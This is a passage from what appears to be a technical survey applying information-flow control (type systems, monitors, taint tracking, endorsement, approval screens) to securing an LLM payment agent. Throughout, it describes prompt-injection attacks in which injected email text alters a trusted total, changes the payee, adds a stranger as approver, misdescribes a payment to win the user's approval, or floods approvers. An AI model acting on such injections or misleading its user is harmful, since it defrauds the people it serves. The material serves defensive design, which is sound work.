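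The proof relies mainly on two lemmas, *simple security* for reading and *confinement* for writing. Simple security guarantees that every variable in an expression of type T is trusted, so the expression has the same value in both runs. If a command has type U cmd, confinement guarantees that it assigns only untrusted variables, so running it leaves all trusted variables unchanged.

The proof then goes through each kind of statement. For an assignment to a trusted variable, the rules require a trusted expression, so by simple security the new value is the same in both runs. An assignment to an untrusted variable cannot affect the trusted part of memory. In a sequence, the first command leaves the two memories in agreement on trusted variables, and the second command starts from those memories.

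In a conditional with a trusted condition, both runs evaluate the condition to the same result and take the same branch. If the condition is untrusted, the runs may take different branches, but the rules require both branches to be U cmds, and by confinement neither changes a trusted variable. The argument for a loop is similar. If the condition is trusted, both runs repeat the body the same number of times, and if it is untrusted, the body changes no trusted variable.

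Some earlier proofs used a modified model of execution in which every value carried a label, updated by Denning's rules. Volpano and colleagues objected that these proofs assume the updates are correct instead of showing it. Their theorem concerns ordinary execution without labels, so a reader can understand the guarantee without trusting the rules. Snelting and Wasserrab (2008), in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*, later produced a machine-checked proof for a simple language with loops but no threads.

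### JFlow and a full-size language

The 1996 language had only whole numbers, variables, branches and loops. Real harnesses also use objects, methods and exceptions. *JFlow* (Myers, 1999) extended Java with labels for all of these. The JFlow compiler, later called Jif, checks the labels, then removes most of them and produces ordinary Java, so the program runs with little overhead.

JFlow's labels concern secrecy, and each lists the owners of some data and the readers each owner permits. For example, a bank account's balance can have the label `{customer:}`, which lets only that customer read it. The compiler compares labels by their order, as in the small language, and uses a program-counter label to catch implicit flows.

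A field has a label, as a variable does. A method can have several, for its arguments, its result, the exceptions it may raise and the conditions under which other code may call it. The last of these, the begin-label, limits the caller's pc. If labels track trust, a `submit` method that updates the total would have the begin-label T. The compiler would then reject a call to it from inside a branch on the model's text, even though the assignment to `spent` is in another method. If a method has no begin-label, code may call it under any pc, but the compiler forbids the method to cause real side effects.

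Exceptions are also a kind of branch, so they needed separate treatment. If a method fails only when a secret has a certain value, whatever runs next can reveal that value. In Denning's original scheme, an exception ended the program. JFlow gives each way of leaving a statement its own label, and passes the exception's label to the code that catches it.

Some labels are unknown until the program runs. A bank may keep all its accounts in one array, each with different readers. JFlow lets a program store a label as a value and test it with a `switch label` statement, which runs a branch only if the data may flow to the destination named in that branch. The test happens at run time, but the compiler checks the code around it. Since the choice of branch can reveal something about the stored label, the compiler adds that label's own secrecy to pc inside the branch.

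The programmer does not have to label everything, because the compiler infers labels for local variables and supplies defaults elsewhere. Myers's example of a password checker needed only three additions to ordinary Java: a label on the stored passwords, a statement of whose authority the code has, and an explicit release of the answer. The release is necessary because even "wrong password" reveals a little about the password. Myers wrote that all practical information-flow systems need an exception like this. The equivalent exception for trust, rather than secrecy, is called endorsement.

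### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is about labels, and people choose the labels for the inputs. If a programmer labels the model's summary T, the checker will accept `spent := read_number(summary)` and the theorem will still be true. The parser that separates the request from the rest of the model's text is also part of the trusted base. If it lets an unrelated sentence affect the amount, that influence enters with the label T.

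The compiler and runtime must execute the program as written. In Denning's example, the language does not check array bounds, so a write past the end of an array could change `LIMIT` even though the program contains no assignment to it. A hardware fault could also turn a certified program into an insecure one.

Unchecked code must not have access to trusted variables. A Python plug-in in the same process as the payment agent could write to `spent` directly, even if the rest of the harness had passed the checker. Existing Java libraries have no flow labels, so Myers suggested wrapping them in JFlow code with reasonable annotations, which someone must then make sure are correct. JFlow also removes some Java features. Like Joe-E, it has no mutable global variables and does not let a program continue after running out of memory, but JFlow's reason is to stop both from carrying information.

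The theorem compares the final values of variables when both runs finish, so it does not cover what someone could learn by timing the program or noticing that it never ends. It also assumes that the program is deterministic. If the check chose a random number for a trusted variable, two runs from identical memories could end differently. The model itself can be random, provided its output enters the program as labelled input.

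A program in the 1996 language receives its input before it starts and produces its output after it ends, but an agent exchanges messages with a model while it runs. The theorem can still cover each request, and the previous section's argument for pure functions then extends the guarantee to the whole conversation.

### Safe programs that the rules reject

The rules look at labels and ignore what a calculation produces, so they reject some programs that are safe. The simplest example has two identical branches:

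```
if "refund" in text then allowed := 0
else allowed := 0
```

The result is always 0, so the text has no influence on it. The checker still rejects both assignments to the trusted variable `allowed`, because the condition raises `pc` to `U`.

A cleverer checker could recognize identical branches, but other cases would defeat it. Let `m` and `n` be trusted positive whole numbers:

```
if m * m = 2 * n * n then spent := read_number(text)
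```

The square root of 2 is irrational, so the condition is never true, the assignment never runs, and the program is safe. But a checker would have to prove a theorem about numbers to verify this. No algorithm can settle every such case, because it would have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given line.

Goguen and Meseguer had already complained that flow analysis produces many cases that cannot actually occur. A proof can reduce their number slightly. For example, Volpano and colleagues accept a branch on untrusted data that creates a temporary variable labelled T, even though the variable's starting value may depend on the branch. Earlier rules would have forbidden this, but it is harmless because confinement stops the branch from passing the value to any trusted variable outside it.

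Some rejected programs do let the text influence the decision, but in a way the designer wants. A harness might contain `if "looks fraudulent" in text then allowed := 0` after the check, so that the model can stop a payment but never approve one. Noninterference forbids even influence that can only cause a refusal. The designer can instead have the model report suspected fraud in a new field of the request. That field has the same label as the payee and the amount, so the checker accepts a condition that reads it.

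## Flows that taint tracking and types miss, 1973 to 2016

The typing rules in the previous section reject some safe programs. Run-time monitors, taint trackers and sometimes those same rules can also accept unsafe programs, in which untrusted text changes a trusted decision. Before Denning published her lattice, computer scientists knew of many ways this could happen.

### The confinement problem

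Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. An operating system can stop the service from reading files the customer has not granted it access to. The confinement problem is to stop the service from passing the data it can read to the service's owner. The service could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or encode a few bits of it in the customer's bill.

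Two of Lampson's examples leak data without sending a message. The first relies on systems that do not let one program write a file while another is reading it. By opening and closing a file, the service can signal one bit at a time to a program that keeps trying to open it. In the second, the service varies how heavily it uses the disk, and another program observes the effect on the machine's speed. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code can make it reliable however small the effect.

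Lampson called paths like the second one covert channels, because nobody designed them to carry information. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the ones he knew, he proposed *masking*. The customer decides in advance what an outsider will observe, such as the program's speed, and the operating system enforces that choice by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Since masking may use many resources, he also suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

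A path of this kind could change a decision in the payment agent. Suppose a model-written program keeps the ledger of past payments locked. If the harness responds to a locked ledger by starting from a total of zero, the check computes 0 + 250 and allows the payment, even though the harness has not copied any value from the model.

### The assignment that never runs

A monitor that tracks labels while a program runs can also miss influence that passes through ordinary branches. Garby and colleagues trace the classic example to Fenton (*Memoryless Subsystems*, 1974) and credit Denning with rewriting it as conventional code. The version below computes `total`, which the payment check will use. The day's true total, `spent`, is 300.

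```
1  total := 0;
2  same_day := 1;
3  if "a new day has begun" in text then same_day := 0;
4  if same_day = 1 then total := spent
```

Assume that at each assignment, the monitor sets the variable's label to the join of the new value's label and the program-counter label, pc. The constants and `spent` are labeled T, and the model's text is labeled U.

| Line | Run with the phrase in the text | Run without the phrase |
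|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total` is 0, label T | `total` is 0, label T |
| 2 | `same_day` is 1, label T | `same_day` is 1, label T |
| 3 | The branch runs under pc = U, so `same_day` becomes 0, label U | The program skips the branch, so `same_day` stays 1, label T |
| 4 | The program skips the branch, so `total` stays 0, label T | The branch runs under pc = T, so `total` becomes 300, label T |

If the text contains the phrase, the check allows a request for 250, because 0 + 250 is below the limit of 500. Otherwise, it refuses the same request. The text therefore determines the value of `total`, but `total` has the label T in both runs.

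The monitor's error begins at line 3 of the run without the phrase. There, the value 1 in `same_day` shows that the phrase was absent, so the variable should have the label U. But the monitor didn't change the label because the assignment never ran. To detect that `same_day` could have had a different value, the monitor would have to analyze the code that the program skipped.

A static checker analyzes both branches. Under the fixed labels of the 1996 type system, it rejects line 3 if `same_day` is labeled T and line 4 if `same_day` is labeled U. Run-time monitors still have this problem, and Garby and colleagues found the same leak in CaMeL, an interpreter for agent programs.

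### Halting instead of relabelling

A monitor that can stop the program can avoid the error without reading skipped code. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, presented such a run-time check, known as *no-sensitive-upgrade*, for languages such as JavaScript. In terms of trust, it halts the program whenever code running under pc = U tries to assign to a variable labelled T.

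Under this rule, the run with the phrase halts at line 3, and the run without it finishes with a total of 300. Every run that finishes therefore has the same trusted result, which satisfies the form of noninterference that ignores unfinished runs.

The rule also halts harmless programs. Suppose the harness keeps a note that no other code reads:

```
note := "none";
if "refund" in text then note := "refund"
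```

The program stops whenever the model's output mentions a refund. The programmer can prevent this by giving `note` the label U before the branch, but has to find every place where this is needed.

The later *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2010) reduces the number of halts. It adds a label, P, for a value that is marked as sensitive in this run but might not be in another. The program can store and copy such a value, and halts only if it branches on that value. The programmer can prevent that halt by adding an annotation before the branch that marks the value as sensitive in every run.

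The monitor can find where the annotations belong by adding one whenever a run would otherwise halt. Austin and Flanagan suggest releasing a web application in this learning mode and switching on enforcement once new annotations become rare. Learning mode offers no information-flow guarantee, so an agent that handles real payments would have to use it only in tests.

### Why a monitor must halt safe programs or read skipped code

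Russo and Sabelfeld (2010) proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that this drawback is unavoidable. They compared run-time monitors with a *flow-sensitive* type system, which checks the whole program before it runs but lets a variable's label change from line to line. If the harness fills a variable from the model's text and then overwrites it with a constant, such a system treats the variable as trusted again.

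Their theorem is that no monitor can have all four of these properties:

- Its decisions do not depend on code further ahead in the program.
- Its decisions do not depend on code in branches that the program skips.
- It is sound, so untrusted input cannot change the trusted output, except by making it stop early.
- It runs every program that the flow-sensitive type system accepts, without altering the program's behaviour.

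The proof applies to the four-line program above. If the branch in line 4 did nothing, the total would always be 0 and the type system would accept the program, so the monitor would have to let it finish. When the text contains the phrase, the original program differs from this variant only in code that does not run. The monitor must therefore let the original finish too, with a total of 0.

If we restore line 4 and make the branch on line 3 do nothing instead, the total is always 300, and the type system accepts this program too. When the phrase is absent, the original again differs from this program only in code that the run skips, so the monitor must let the original finish with a total of 300. The monitor has now accepted two runs of the original program whose trusted totals differ because of the text, so it is unsound.

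No-sensitive-upgrade lacks the last property, since it halts some programs that the type system accepts. When a program branches on untrusted data, Russo and Sabelfeld's *hybrid* monitors read the skipped branch and raise the labels of the variables it would have assigned. In the four-line program, a hybrid monitor gives `total` the label U in both runs, so the harness can refuse to use `total`.

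Russo and Sabelfeld proved that hybrid monitors are sound and accept more than the type system does. For example, a harness might take the total from the model's text at weekends and from the ledger on weekdays, using a trusted clock to determine the day. The type system rejects the whole program, but a hybrid monitor allows the weekday runs, which don't use the text. Finding the variables that a branch may change is simple in their small language but harder in languages like Python, where several names can refer to the same object.

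A static checker reports a problem to the programmer before the agent starts, whereas a monitor may stop the agent in the middle of a payment.

### What taint tracking guarantees

Most taint trackers don't try to track information that flows through branches, which keeps their overhead low and makes them practical. Perl and Ruby have had taint tracking built in. In *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues asked what such tools do guarantee.

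Their answer starts from a single run. Record the assignments and outputs that the run performs, in order, and discard the tests that led to them. What remains is a straight-line program, which can be treated as a function f from the starting memory to the outputs. The original program satisfies *explicit secrecy* if, for every f obtained in this way,

out(f, m) = out(f, m′) for all starting memories m and m′ that agree on public data,

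where out(f, m) is the output that f produces from m. Schoepe and colleagues state the property for secrets and note that it works equally well for trust. For the payment agent, the memories must agree on trusted data, and the outputs are the trusted results.

The harness that reads the day's total from the model's summary fails the test because its recorded assignment, `spent := read_number(summary)`, gives different totals for different summaries. The faulty reset passes because its record contains only `spent := 0` when its branch runs and is empty when it doesn't. Neither record uses the text, even though the text determines which one occurs.

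Schoepe and colleagues proved that simplified versions of several taint trackers enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that every run the tracker does not stop satisfies that property. These trackers include the mechanisms behind BAP and BitBlaze, two tools that analyse machine code.

Explicit secrecy is neither weaker nor stronger than noninterference. In the next program, n is a number from the model's text:

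```
if n = 0 then spent := n else spent := 0
```

The total is always 0, so the text does not interfere with it. But one run copies an untrusted value into `spent`, so the program violates explicit secrecy and a taint tracker would flag it.

The omission of branches matters for argument integrity too. A programmer might find the payee by searching the model's text for known names:

```
for each p in PAYEES do
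    if p in text then payee := p
```

A taint tracker treats `payee` as trusted because the harness copied it from `PAYEES`, but the model's output determined which name the harness copied. If an injected email makes the model mention the power company instead of the landlord, a rule requiring the payee to have a trusted label will not stop the payment.

How often such flows matter in practice depends on who wrote the code. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) studied security problems in JavaScript and found that lightweight taint analysis was enough for most of them. They found no evidence that tracking hidden implicit flows, which arise from assignments that never run, would have revealed problems that simpler analyses miss. These results are a good reason to use taint tracking to look for mistakes in a harness. They don't extend to programs that a model writes under an attacker's influence,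 because an attacker who chooses the code can deliberately send information through its branches.

### Label creep

Following branches also has a drawback, which security researchers call *label creep*. A join can only keep a label the same or raise it, so as a program runs, more and more of its data may become untrusted.

Suppose a run-time monitor labels the amount in a request U (untrusted). After the first payment, `spent := spent + amount` makes the total untrusted. Every later check reads the total, so every later decision is untrusted too, and a harness that acts only on trusted decisions can make no more payments. Branches spread the label faster. If the harness tests the model's text near the start of a long procedure and does most of its work in the branches that follow, a hybrid monitor applies the label U to every variable that either branch might assign.

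The guarantee still holds, but the labels no longer help separate acceptable actions from dangerous ones. The designer may then be tempted to switch off the check or mark everything as trusted.

Fixed labels prevent creep by rejecting the assignment that would cause it. The previous section's label R, which marks requests, solves the problem with the total because requests are supposed to affect it. In a flow-sensitive system, overwriting the value also lowers the label, but only outside untrusted branches. If the untrusted value is needed, someone has to endorse it.

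### Programs that crash or never finish

The soundness theorem for the 1996 type system compares only runs that finish, so it doesn't cover leaks through whether a program finishes. Researchers often dismissed this gap, arguing that such a leak reveals at most one bit. Myers used this argument for JFlow, whose programs end when they run out of memory.

Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that the argument fails if a program produces output as it runs. Their example counts upwards and stops making progress when it reaches the secret:

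```
for i = 0 to maximum do
    output i;
    if i = secret then (while true do skip)
```

An observer sees the numbers up to the secret and then no further output. The typing rules accept the program because the branch on the secret doesn't assign or output anything. Askarov and colleagues wrote equivalent programs for three information-flow tools, including Jif, the successor to JFlow. A deliberate crash leaked the secret as well as an endless loop did. On a 3 GHz computer, their test program leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. They estimated that leaking a credit card number, at about 50 bits, would take 18½ days.

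They also proved a limit on such leaks. At each step, an accepted program has only one possible next output, so the observer learns only whether that output appears or the program stops producing output. After t outputs, the observer can distinguish at most t + 1 cases. For a random secret of N bits, the leak improves the chance of guessing it by at most t/2ᴺ, which is negligible for a 128-bit key.

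That limit applies to a single run. Birgisson and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Multi-run security*, considered an attacker who can run a program repeatedly with different inputs. In this program, h is the secret, l is the attacker's input, and `&` compares the two numbers bit by bit:

```
while (h & l) != 0 do skip
```

The attacker sets l to 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. The program hangs exactly when the corresponding bit of the secret is 1, so N runs reveal an N-bit secret. In a test with Jif, Birgisson and Sabelfeld extracted about one bit per second, fast enough to obtain a credit card number within a minute. They propose a type system that forbids loop conditions from depending on both secret and attacker-controlled data. Repeated runs can then reveal at most one bit beyond what the designer chose to release. Automatic retries can supply the repeated runs, as Garby and colleagues found with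 a retry loop around CaMeL.

### When one bit decides a payment

Lampson's less demanding remedy, limiting the capacity of a channel, offers little protection to authorization logic. A decision to allow or refuse a payment has only two possible values, so one bit of influence can determine it. By contrast, an attacker who learns one bit of a 128-bit key still faces 2¹²⁷ possibilities.

*Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* points out that untrusted data, as well as secrets, can change whether a program finishes. Suppose a programmer wants the rent to go out even if the payment check has a temporary fault:

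```
try:     decision = authorize(r)
except:  decision = ALLOW
```

The payment of 250 can go through if the model writes a reply so large that the process runs out of memory during the check. A harness must *fail closed*, which means it pays only after the check returns an explicit `ALLOW` and treats a crash, a timeout or a malformed answer as a refusal.

If a static checker has accepted the program and the check fails closed, model text outside the request can only block payments. Any answer the check returns depends only on the policy, the state and the request, so the other text can prevent an approval but cannot produce one that the check would have refused. This still strictly violates request-only influence. The violation matters little for an agent that handles only its own requests, since the model could block a payment anyway by not requesting it. It matters more if several agents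 share one check, because one model's text could block another agent's payments.

With a monitor that halts programs, failing closed may not be enough. Consider this way of setting the total under no-sensitive-upgrade:

```
total := 0;
if not ("a new day has begun" in text) then total := spent
```

Without the phrase, the program tries to assign to a trusted variable inside an untrusted branch, so the monitor halts it and the harness refuses the payment. With the phrase, the program skips the branch and keeps a trusted total of 0, so the harness allows the request for 250. Every run that finishes has the same total, so the monitor's guarantee holds, but the text still determines whether the agent pays. A programmer would probably notice this mistake, because the agent would halt on almost every ordinary text. A static checker would reject the program before it ran.

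Unfinished runs can also leave damaged state behind. Suppose the harness rebuilds the day's total from its ledger, in which each entry has a trusted amount and a memo written by the model:

```
total := 0;
for each payment in ledger do
    total := total + payment.amount;
    parse(payment.memo)
```

The ledger contains payments of 100 and 200. If parsing assigns no trusted variable, the typing rules accept the program. But a memo that crashes the parser at the first entry leaves `total` at 100. If a supervisor program then restarts the agent from the last saved total, the check computes 100 + 250 = 350 and allows a payment it should have refused. A longer ledger would give the model more totals to choose from, just as Askarov and colleagues' program reveals more than one bit by stopping partway through its output. The harness should discard partial results after a crash and refuse payments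 until it has rebuilt the total in full.

The effects of repeated runs can add up in a similar way. If the supervisor switches to a simpler check after three crashes, the model can force the switch by causing three crashes.

Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, describe the usual compromise. Programmers accept the weaker guarantee for code they trust not to exploit termination. For untrusted code, they want the stronger guarantee, which also covers whether a program keeps making progress. In an agent, the weaker guarantee could be enough for the harness if it fails closed. Model-written programs need the stronger one, or at least a separate process with its own time and memory limits, so that exhausting either does not crash the check.

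### Delay between the check and the payment

The typing rules also don't account for how long a program takes. A long reply might delay the check until after midnight, but the model could get the same benefit by waiting. A delay between the check and the payment is more dangerous, because the state may change.

Another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw can arise if the harness adds a payment to `spent` only after the bank confirms it. Suppose `spent` is 300 and the model submits two requests for 200 each. The harness checks the second while still waiting for the bank to confirm the first. Both checks compute 300 + 200 = 500 and pass, and the day's spending reaches 700. A model-written program could make this more likely by overloading the machine, which lengthens the wait.

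The payment program in the opening section adds the amount to `spent` before calling `pay`. That closes the gap only if the harness performs the check and the addition as one indivisible step, so that no other request can run between them. If the bank later rejects the payment, the harness can subtract the amount from `spent`.

The policy can also change during the delay. If the user removes the power company from the list while a payment to it is waiting, the earlier `ALLOW` is out of date. The harness should therefore check the payee again immediately before paying, and prevent changes to the list until it has sent the payment. A human approval can also become outdated if the request changes after the person has seen it.

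## Endorsement and authorization as information flow, 1999 to 2017

Strict noninterference would stop the payment agent from doing some ordinary tasks. Suppose the user asks it to pay a plumber whose invoice arrived by email. The plumber isn't on the list of payees, and the name appears only in the email, which has the label U (untrusted). The list has the label T (trusted), so the checker rejects any code that copies the name from the email into the list. Unless the user types the name in, some part of the program has to treat an untrusted value as trusted.

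*Endorsement* is the operation that does this. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. *Declassification*, the counterpart for secrecy, releases information that a label would otherwise protect, such as the answer from Myers's password checker. The plumber's name could enter the list like this:

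```
name := payee_from(email);              # label U
ok   := user_confirms(name);            # label T
if ok then
    PAYEES := PAYEES + endorse(name)    # the endorsed name has label T
```

`endorse` returns the name unchanged and checks nothing. Any protection comes from the code around it, which in this case is the user's confirmation.

A program that endorses untrusted data no longer satisfies noninterference, since two emails with different names can produce different lists. Cecchetti and colleagues proved a weaker property for their small language. If changing an untrusted input between two runs changes something trusted, at least one of the runs endorsed untrusted data. A reviewer can therefore start with the endorsements, but also needs to know that an attacker cannot control them.

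### Robust declassification

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) first addressed this problem for secrecy, using an abstract model of a system's states. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) later restated the condition for programs. A program may release secrets, but an attacker must not affect what it releases or whether it does so. An attacker who interferes with the program then learns no more than one who only watches.

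Let P[a] be the program with the attacker's code a inserted wherever untrusted code can run. Write P[a](s₁) ≈ P[a](s₂) if an observer cannot tell a run with secret s₁ from a run with secret s₂. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the condition is

if P[a](s₁) ≈ P[a](s₂), then P[a′](s₁) ≈ P[a′](s₂), for all attacks a and a′ and all secrets s₁ and s₂.

Suppose the payment agent can publish the household's bank balance in a report, and `share` comes from the model's output:

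```
if share = 1 then report := declassify(balance)
```

If an attack sets `share` to 0, the report is the same whether the balance is 300 or 900. If another attack sets it to 1, the report reveals the balance. The condition fails because the choice of attack determines whether an outsider can tell the two balances apart.

The typing rule for `declassify` requires a trusted program-counter label, which rules out this program because its branch depends on `share`. The rule also requires the released data to be trusted, because an attacker who could write to `balance` might copy a different secret into it before the release. If `share` came from the user's own settings and `balance` from the bank, the checker would accept the program.

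Some useful programs break the condition. Myers and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells information and lets an untrusted buyer choose which of two items to receive. They allow such a program if it endorses the buyer's choice. To define what the program must still guarantee, they treat `endorse` as if it could return any value. The same assumption is useful when reviewing the payment agent, because an attacker could put any name in the email.

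Their rule for `endorse` also requires a trusted program-counter label. It therefore rejects this shortcut:

```
if "the user has already agreed" in text then
    PAYEES := PAYEES + endorse(name)
```

The model's text determines whether the endorsement happens, so the model could approve its own payee.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Those rules still accept some insecure programs. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a password checker that endorses a guess, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the answer. The programmer has labelled the guess as both untrusted and secret:

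```
function check(guess):
    g = endorse(guess)
    return declassify(g == password)
```

Faulty or malicious code elsewhere can pass in `password` itself as the guess. The type system accepts the call because one secret is flowing into another, so someone who does not know the password can log in.

An agent could have this flaw if its harness stores the user's PIN behind a handle, as *Agenra* does with other values. The model could submit the handle as its guess, and the harness would replace it with the correct PIN. The model would pass the check without reading the PIN.

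Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with *transparent endorsement*, which lets a program endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. The checker rejects `endorse(guess)` because the guess is labeled too secret for the person guessing to read. If the programmer relabels the guess as readable by that person, the endorsement passes, but the checker then rejects any code that copies the password into the guess, because that would leak the password.

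Transparent endorsement also prevents cheating in a sealed-bid auction. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but in a badly labelled program he can set his own bid to hers plus one. If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, he wins by the smallest possible margin. The rule forbids that endorsement because the bid contains information Bob could not have read.

*Nonmalleable information flow* combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. The name comes from cryptography, where an attacker can predictably alter a malleable encrypted message without reading it. Under the combined rules, data that is both secret and untrusted must remain both.

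The 2017 definition refers to the endorsements that a program performs, so it rejects some harmless programs. For example, it rejects an auction that endorses Bob's bid but always returns 0, even though the bid has no effect. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) replaces it with a definition based on behaviour. Under the new definition, a program is secure if, for every attacker, some attacker restricted to inserting values it knows could produce the same results.

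Kanniwadi and Myers also proved, with the proof checker Rocq, that in a program that passes their type system, an attacker who can interfere at any point is no more powerful than one who can act only at `endorse` and `declassify` statements. This result supports reviewing only those statements. It is also a reason to make endorsement an explicit construct in languages for agents.

A reviewer still has to judge each exception. The plumber program satisfies all these rules even if the invoice is a forgery, because the rules restrict who can influence an endorsement and don't depend on who sent the email.

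### Trust relations as data

A program must also determine who may make an exception. Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* describes a model in which users control the declassification of their own data. A label names an owner, and only code acting for that owner may relax it. The system checks this by looking up *delegations*, which are records that one party may act for another. *Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Liu and Myers, 2015) showed that an attacker who can influence those records can influence the result of the check.

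In their example, a company called Acme lets its employees read its trade secrets. A competitor called Rival has persuaded Bob, an employee, to leak them. Bob has no authority to declassify the secrets, but he can choose who acts for him, so he adds a delegation to Rival. Rival now acts for Bob, and Bob acts for the employees group, so Acme's system treats Rival as authorized to read the secrets and releases them itself.

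Arden and colleagues stop this by labelling each delegation with its confidentiality and integrity. Only integrity matters here:

| Delegation | Integrity label | Can an answer that needs Acme's integrity use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob acts for Employees | Acme | Yes |
| Rival acts for Bob | Bob | No |

A query then has the form

H; c; pc; ℓ ⊢ p ≽ q

which asks whether p acts for q. H is the collection of delegations, and c is the computer working out the answer. The *derivation label* ℓ limits which delegations the answer may rely on. The *query label* pc records what influenced the decision to ask.

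Acme asks whether Rival acts for Employees, with ℓ set to Acme's integrity. The only chain from Rival to Employees uses both delegations. The second has only Bob's integrity, so the system cannot use it and answers no. Showing that Bob acts for Employees needs only the first delegation, so Bob keeps his normal access.

The query label stops a different attack. Bob expects to lose his job and wants to copy Acme's client list into a file under his own label, so that Acme cannot later revoke his access. The delegation he relies on is genuine and carries Acme's label. But Bob caused the query, so its label has only his integrity, which is too low to justify relabelling Acme's data.

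Arden and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove a property they call robust authorization, which ensures that delegations less trusted than ℓ cannot affect the answer to a query. The proof covers the rules for answering queries, and a real system must also label its queries accurately. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) builds the approach into a programming language that guarantees noninterference and robust declassification.

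The payment agent could have Acme's problem if it let anyone in a contact group called "household" approve payments. Suppose it also has a tool for editing contacts, and an injected email causes the model to add a stranger to the group. The payee list and `authorize` are unchanged, but the stranger can now approve payments. This breaks policy integrity, though a designer might not think of the address book as part of the policy. If the harness labels the new entry U and looks up approvers with a derivation label of T, the lookup ignores the stranger.

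### Approval as endorsement

Many agents ask a person for approval before acting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 15 such systems, most of which ask about each command or tool call. In information-flow terms, clicking "Approve" endorses the request.

Suppose a prompt injection in an email causes the model to request a payment of 200 to the power company, and the model describes this to the user as "July rent for the landlord, 200". The user clicks "Approve", and the harness labels the click T, even though the click depended on a description labeled U. By trusting the click, the harness has endorsed the model's description without an `endorse` statement that a reviewer could find.

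Request-only influence, as the opening section defined it, does not exclude this, because it compares runs that receive the same human approvals. To include the user, let v be what the screen shows and let h be the user's response to it. The approval a and the decision d are then

a = h(v)

d = f(p, s, r, a)

where p is the policy, s the stored state and r the request. If v is the model's description, two runs with the same request can show different descriptions, get different clicks and end in different decisions. If trusted code builds the screen from the request, so that v = render(r), the same request always produces the same screen. The model can then influence the click only through the request, provided the user has seen nothing else from the model.

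Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval screen controlled by a gateway outside the agent's reach. The gateway displays the actual tool call and executes only the stored call that the user approved. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate area marked as untrusted. Different calls must also produce different screens, or a user could approve one payment while looking at the description of another.

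European payment rules similarly require that a payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code become invalid if either changes, as Kodathala and colleagues explain. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes an agent system in which a changed action also needs a new approval, and each approval permits only one execution. The system also separates questions from approvals. If it asks why the user wants to cancel an order, the answer supplies a reason but does not authorize the cancellation.

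The code that displays an approval request is part of the trusted computing base. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the user approves a request by having a key on their phone sign a value derived from it. The signature covers the request but not the page that displayed it, so it proves what the user saw only if the page showed the request accurately.

### What the request fields leave out

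An accurate screen can still be hard to understand. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes this problem in cryptocurrency wallets, which may show an address and an amount without explaining what the user's signature will authorize.

The fields of a request can also be clear and correct while the information that makes it unsafe is elsewhere. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction causes the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the file name and the recipient all look normal.

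Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a full log also added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
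| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Even with the exact arguments, people approved more than two-fifths of the unsafe requests. Unsafe approvals fell further when the instructions and the history were added, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The study varied how much information people saw, so it does not measure the effect of a deliberately false description.

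For the plumber's invoice, a screen built from the request might show the correct name, the amount and an account number. If a fraudster sent the email, the screen would accurately show the fraudster's account number. A harness that tracks labels could also show that the number came from an email and had never appeared in an earlier payment. That would give the user a reason to phone the plumber, but the labels could not show whose account it was.

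The model can also influence the user outside the approval screen. It might write in the chat that the plumber has changed banks, which would make an unfamiliar account number look normal. It also controls how often the user has to decide. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though trusted code had built every screen.

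## Run-time labels around language models, 2023 to 2026

Type checkers and taint trackers follow labels through individual program statements, but a language model contains no such statements. It computes each token (a word or part of one) of its reply from its whole context, which is all the text in the conversation so far. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any input token may therefore affect any output token.

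To avoid missing any influence, a system has to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. The payment agent's output is labeled T (trusted) while the agent has read only the user's request, but once it opens an email, its output is labeled U (untrusted) for the rest of the conversation. If the harness refuses payments requested from an untrusted context, the agent can then no longer pay even a landlord the user named.

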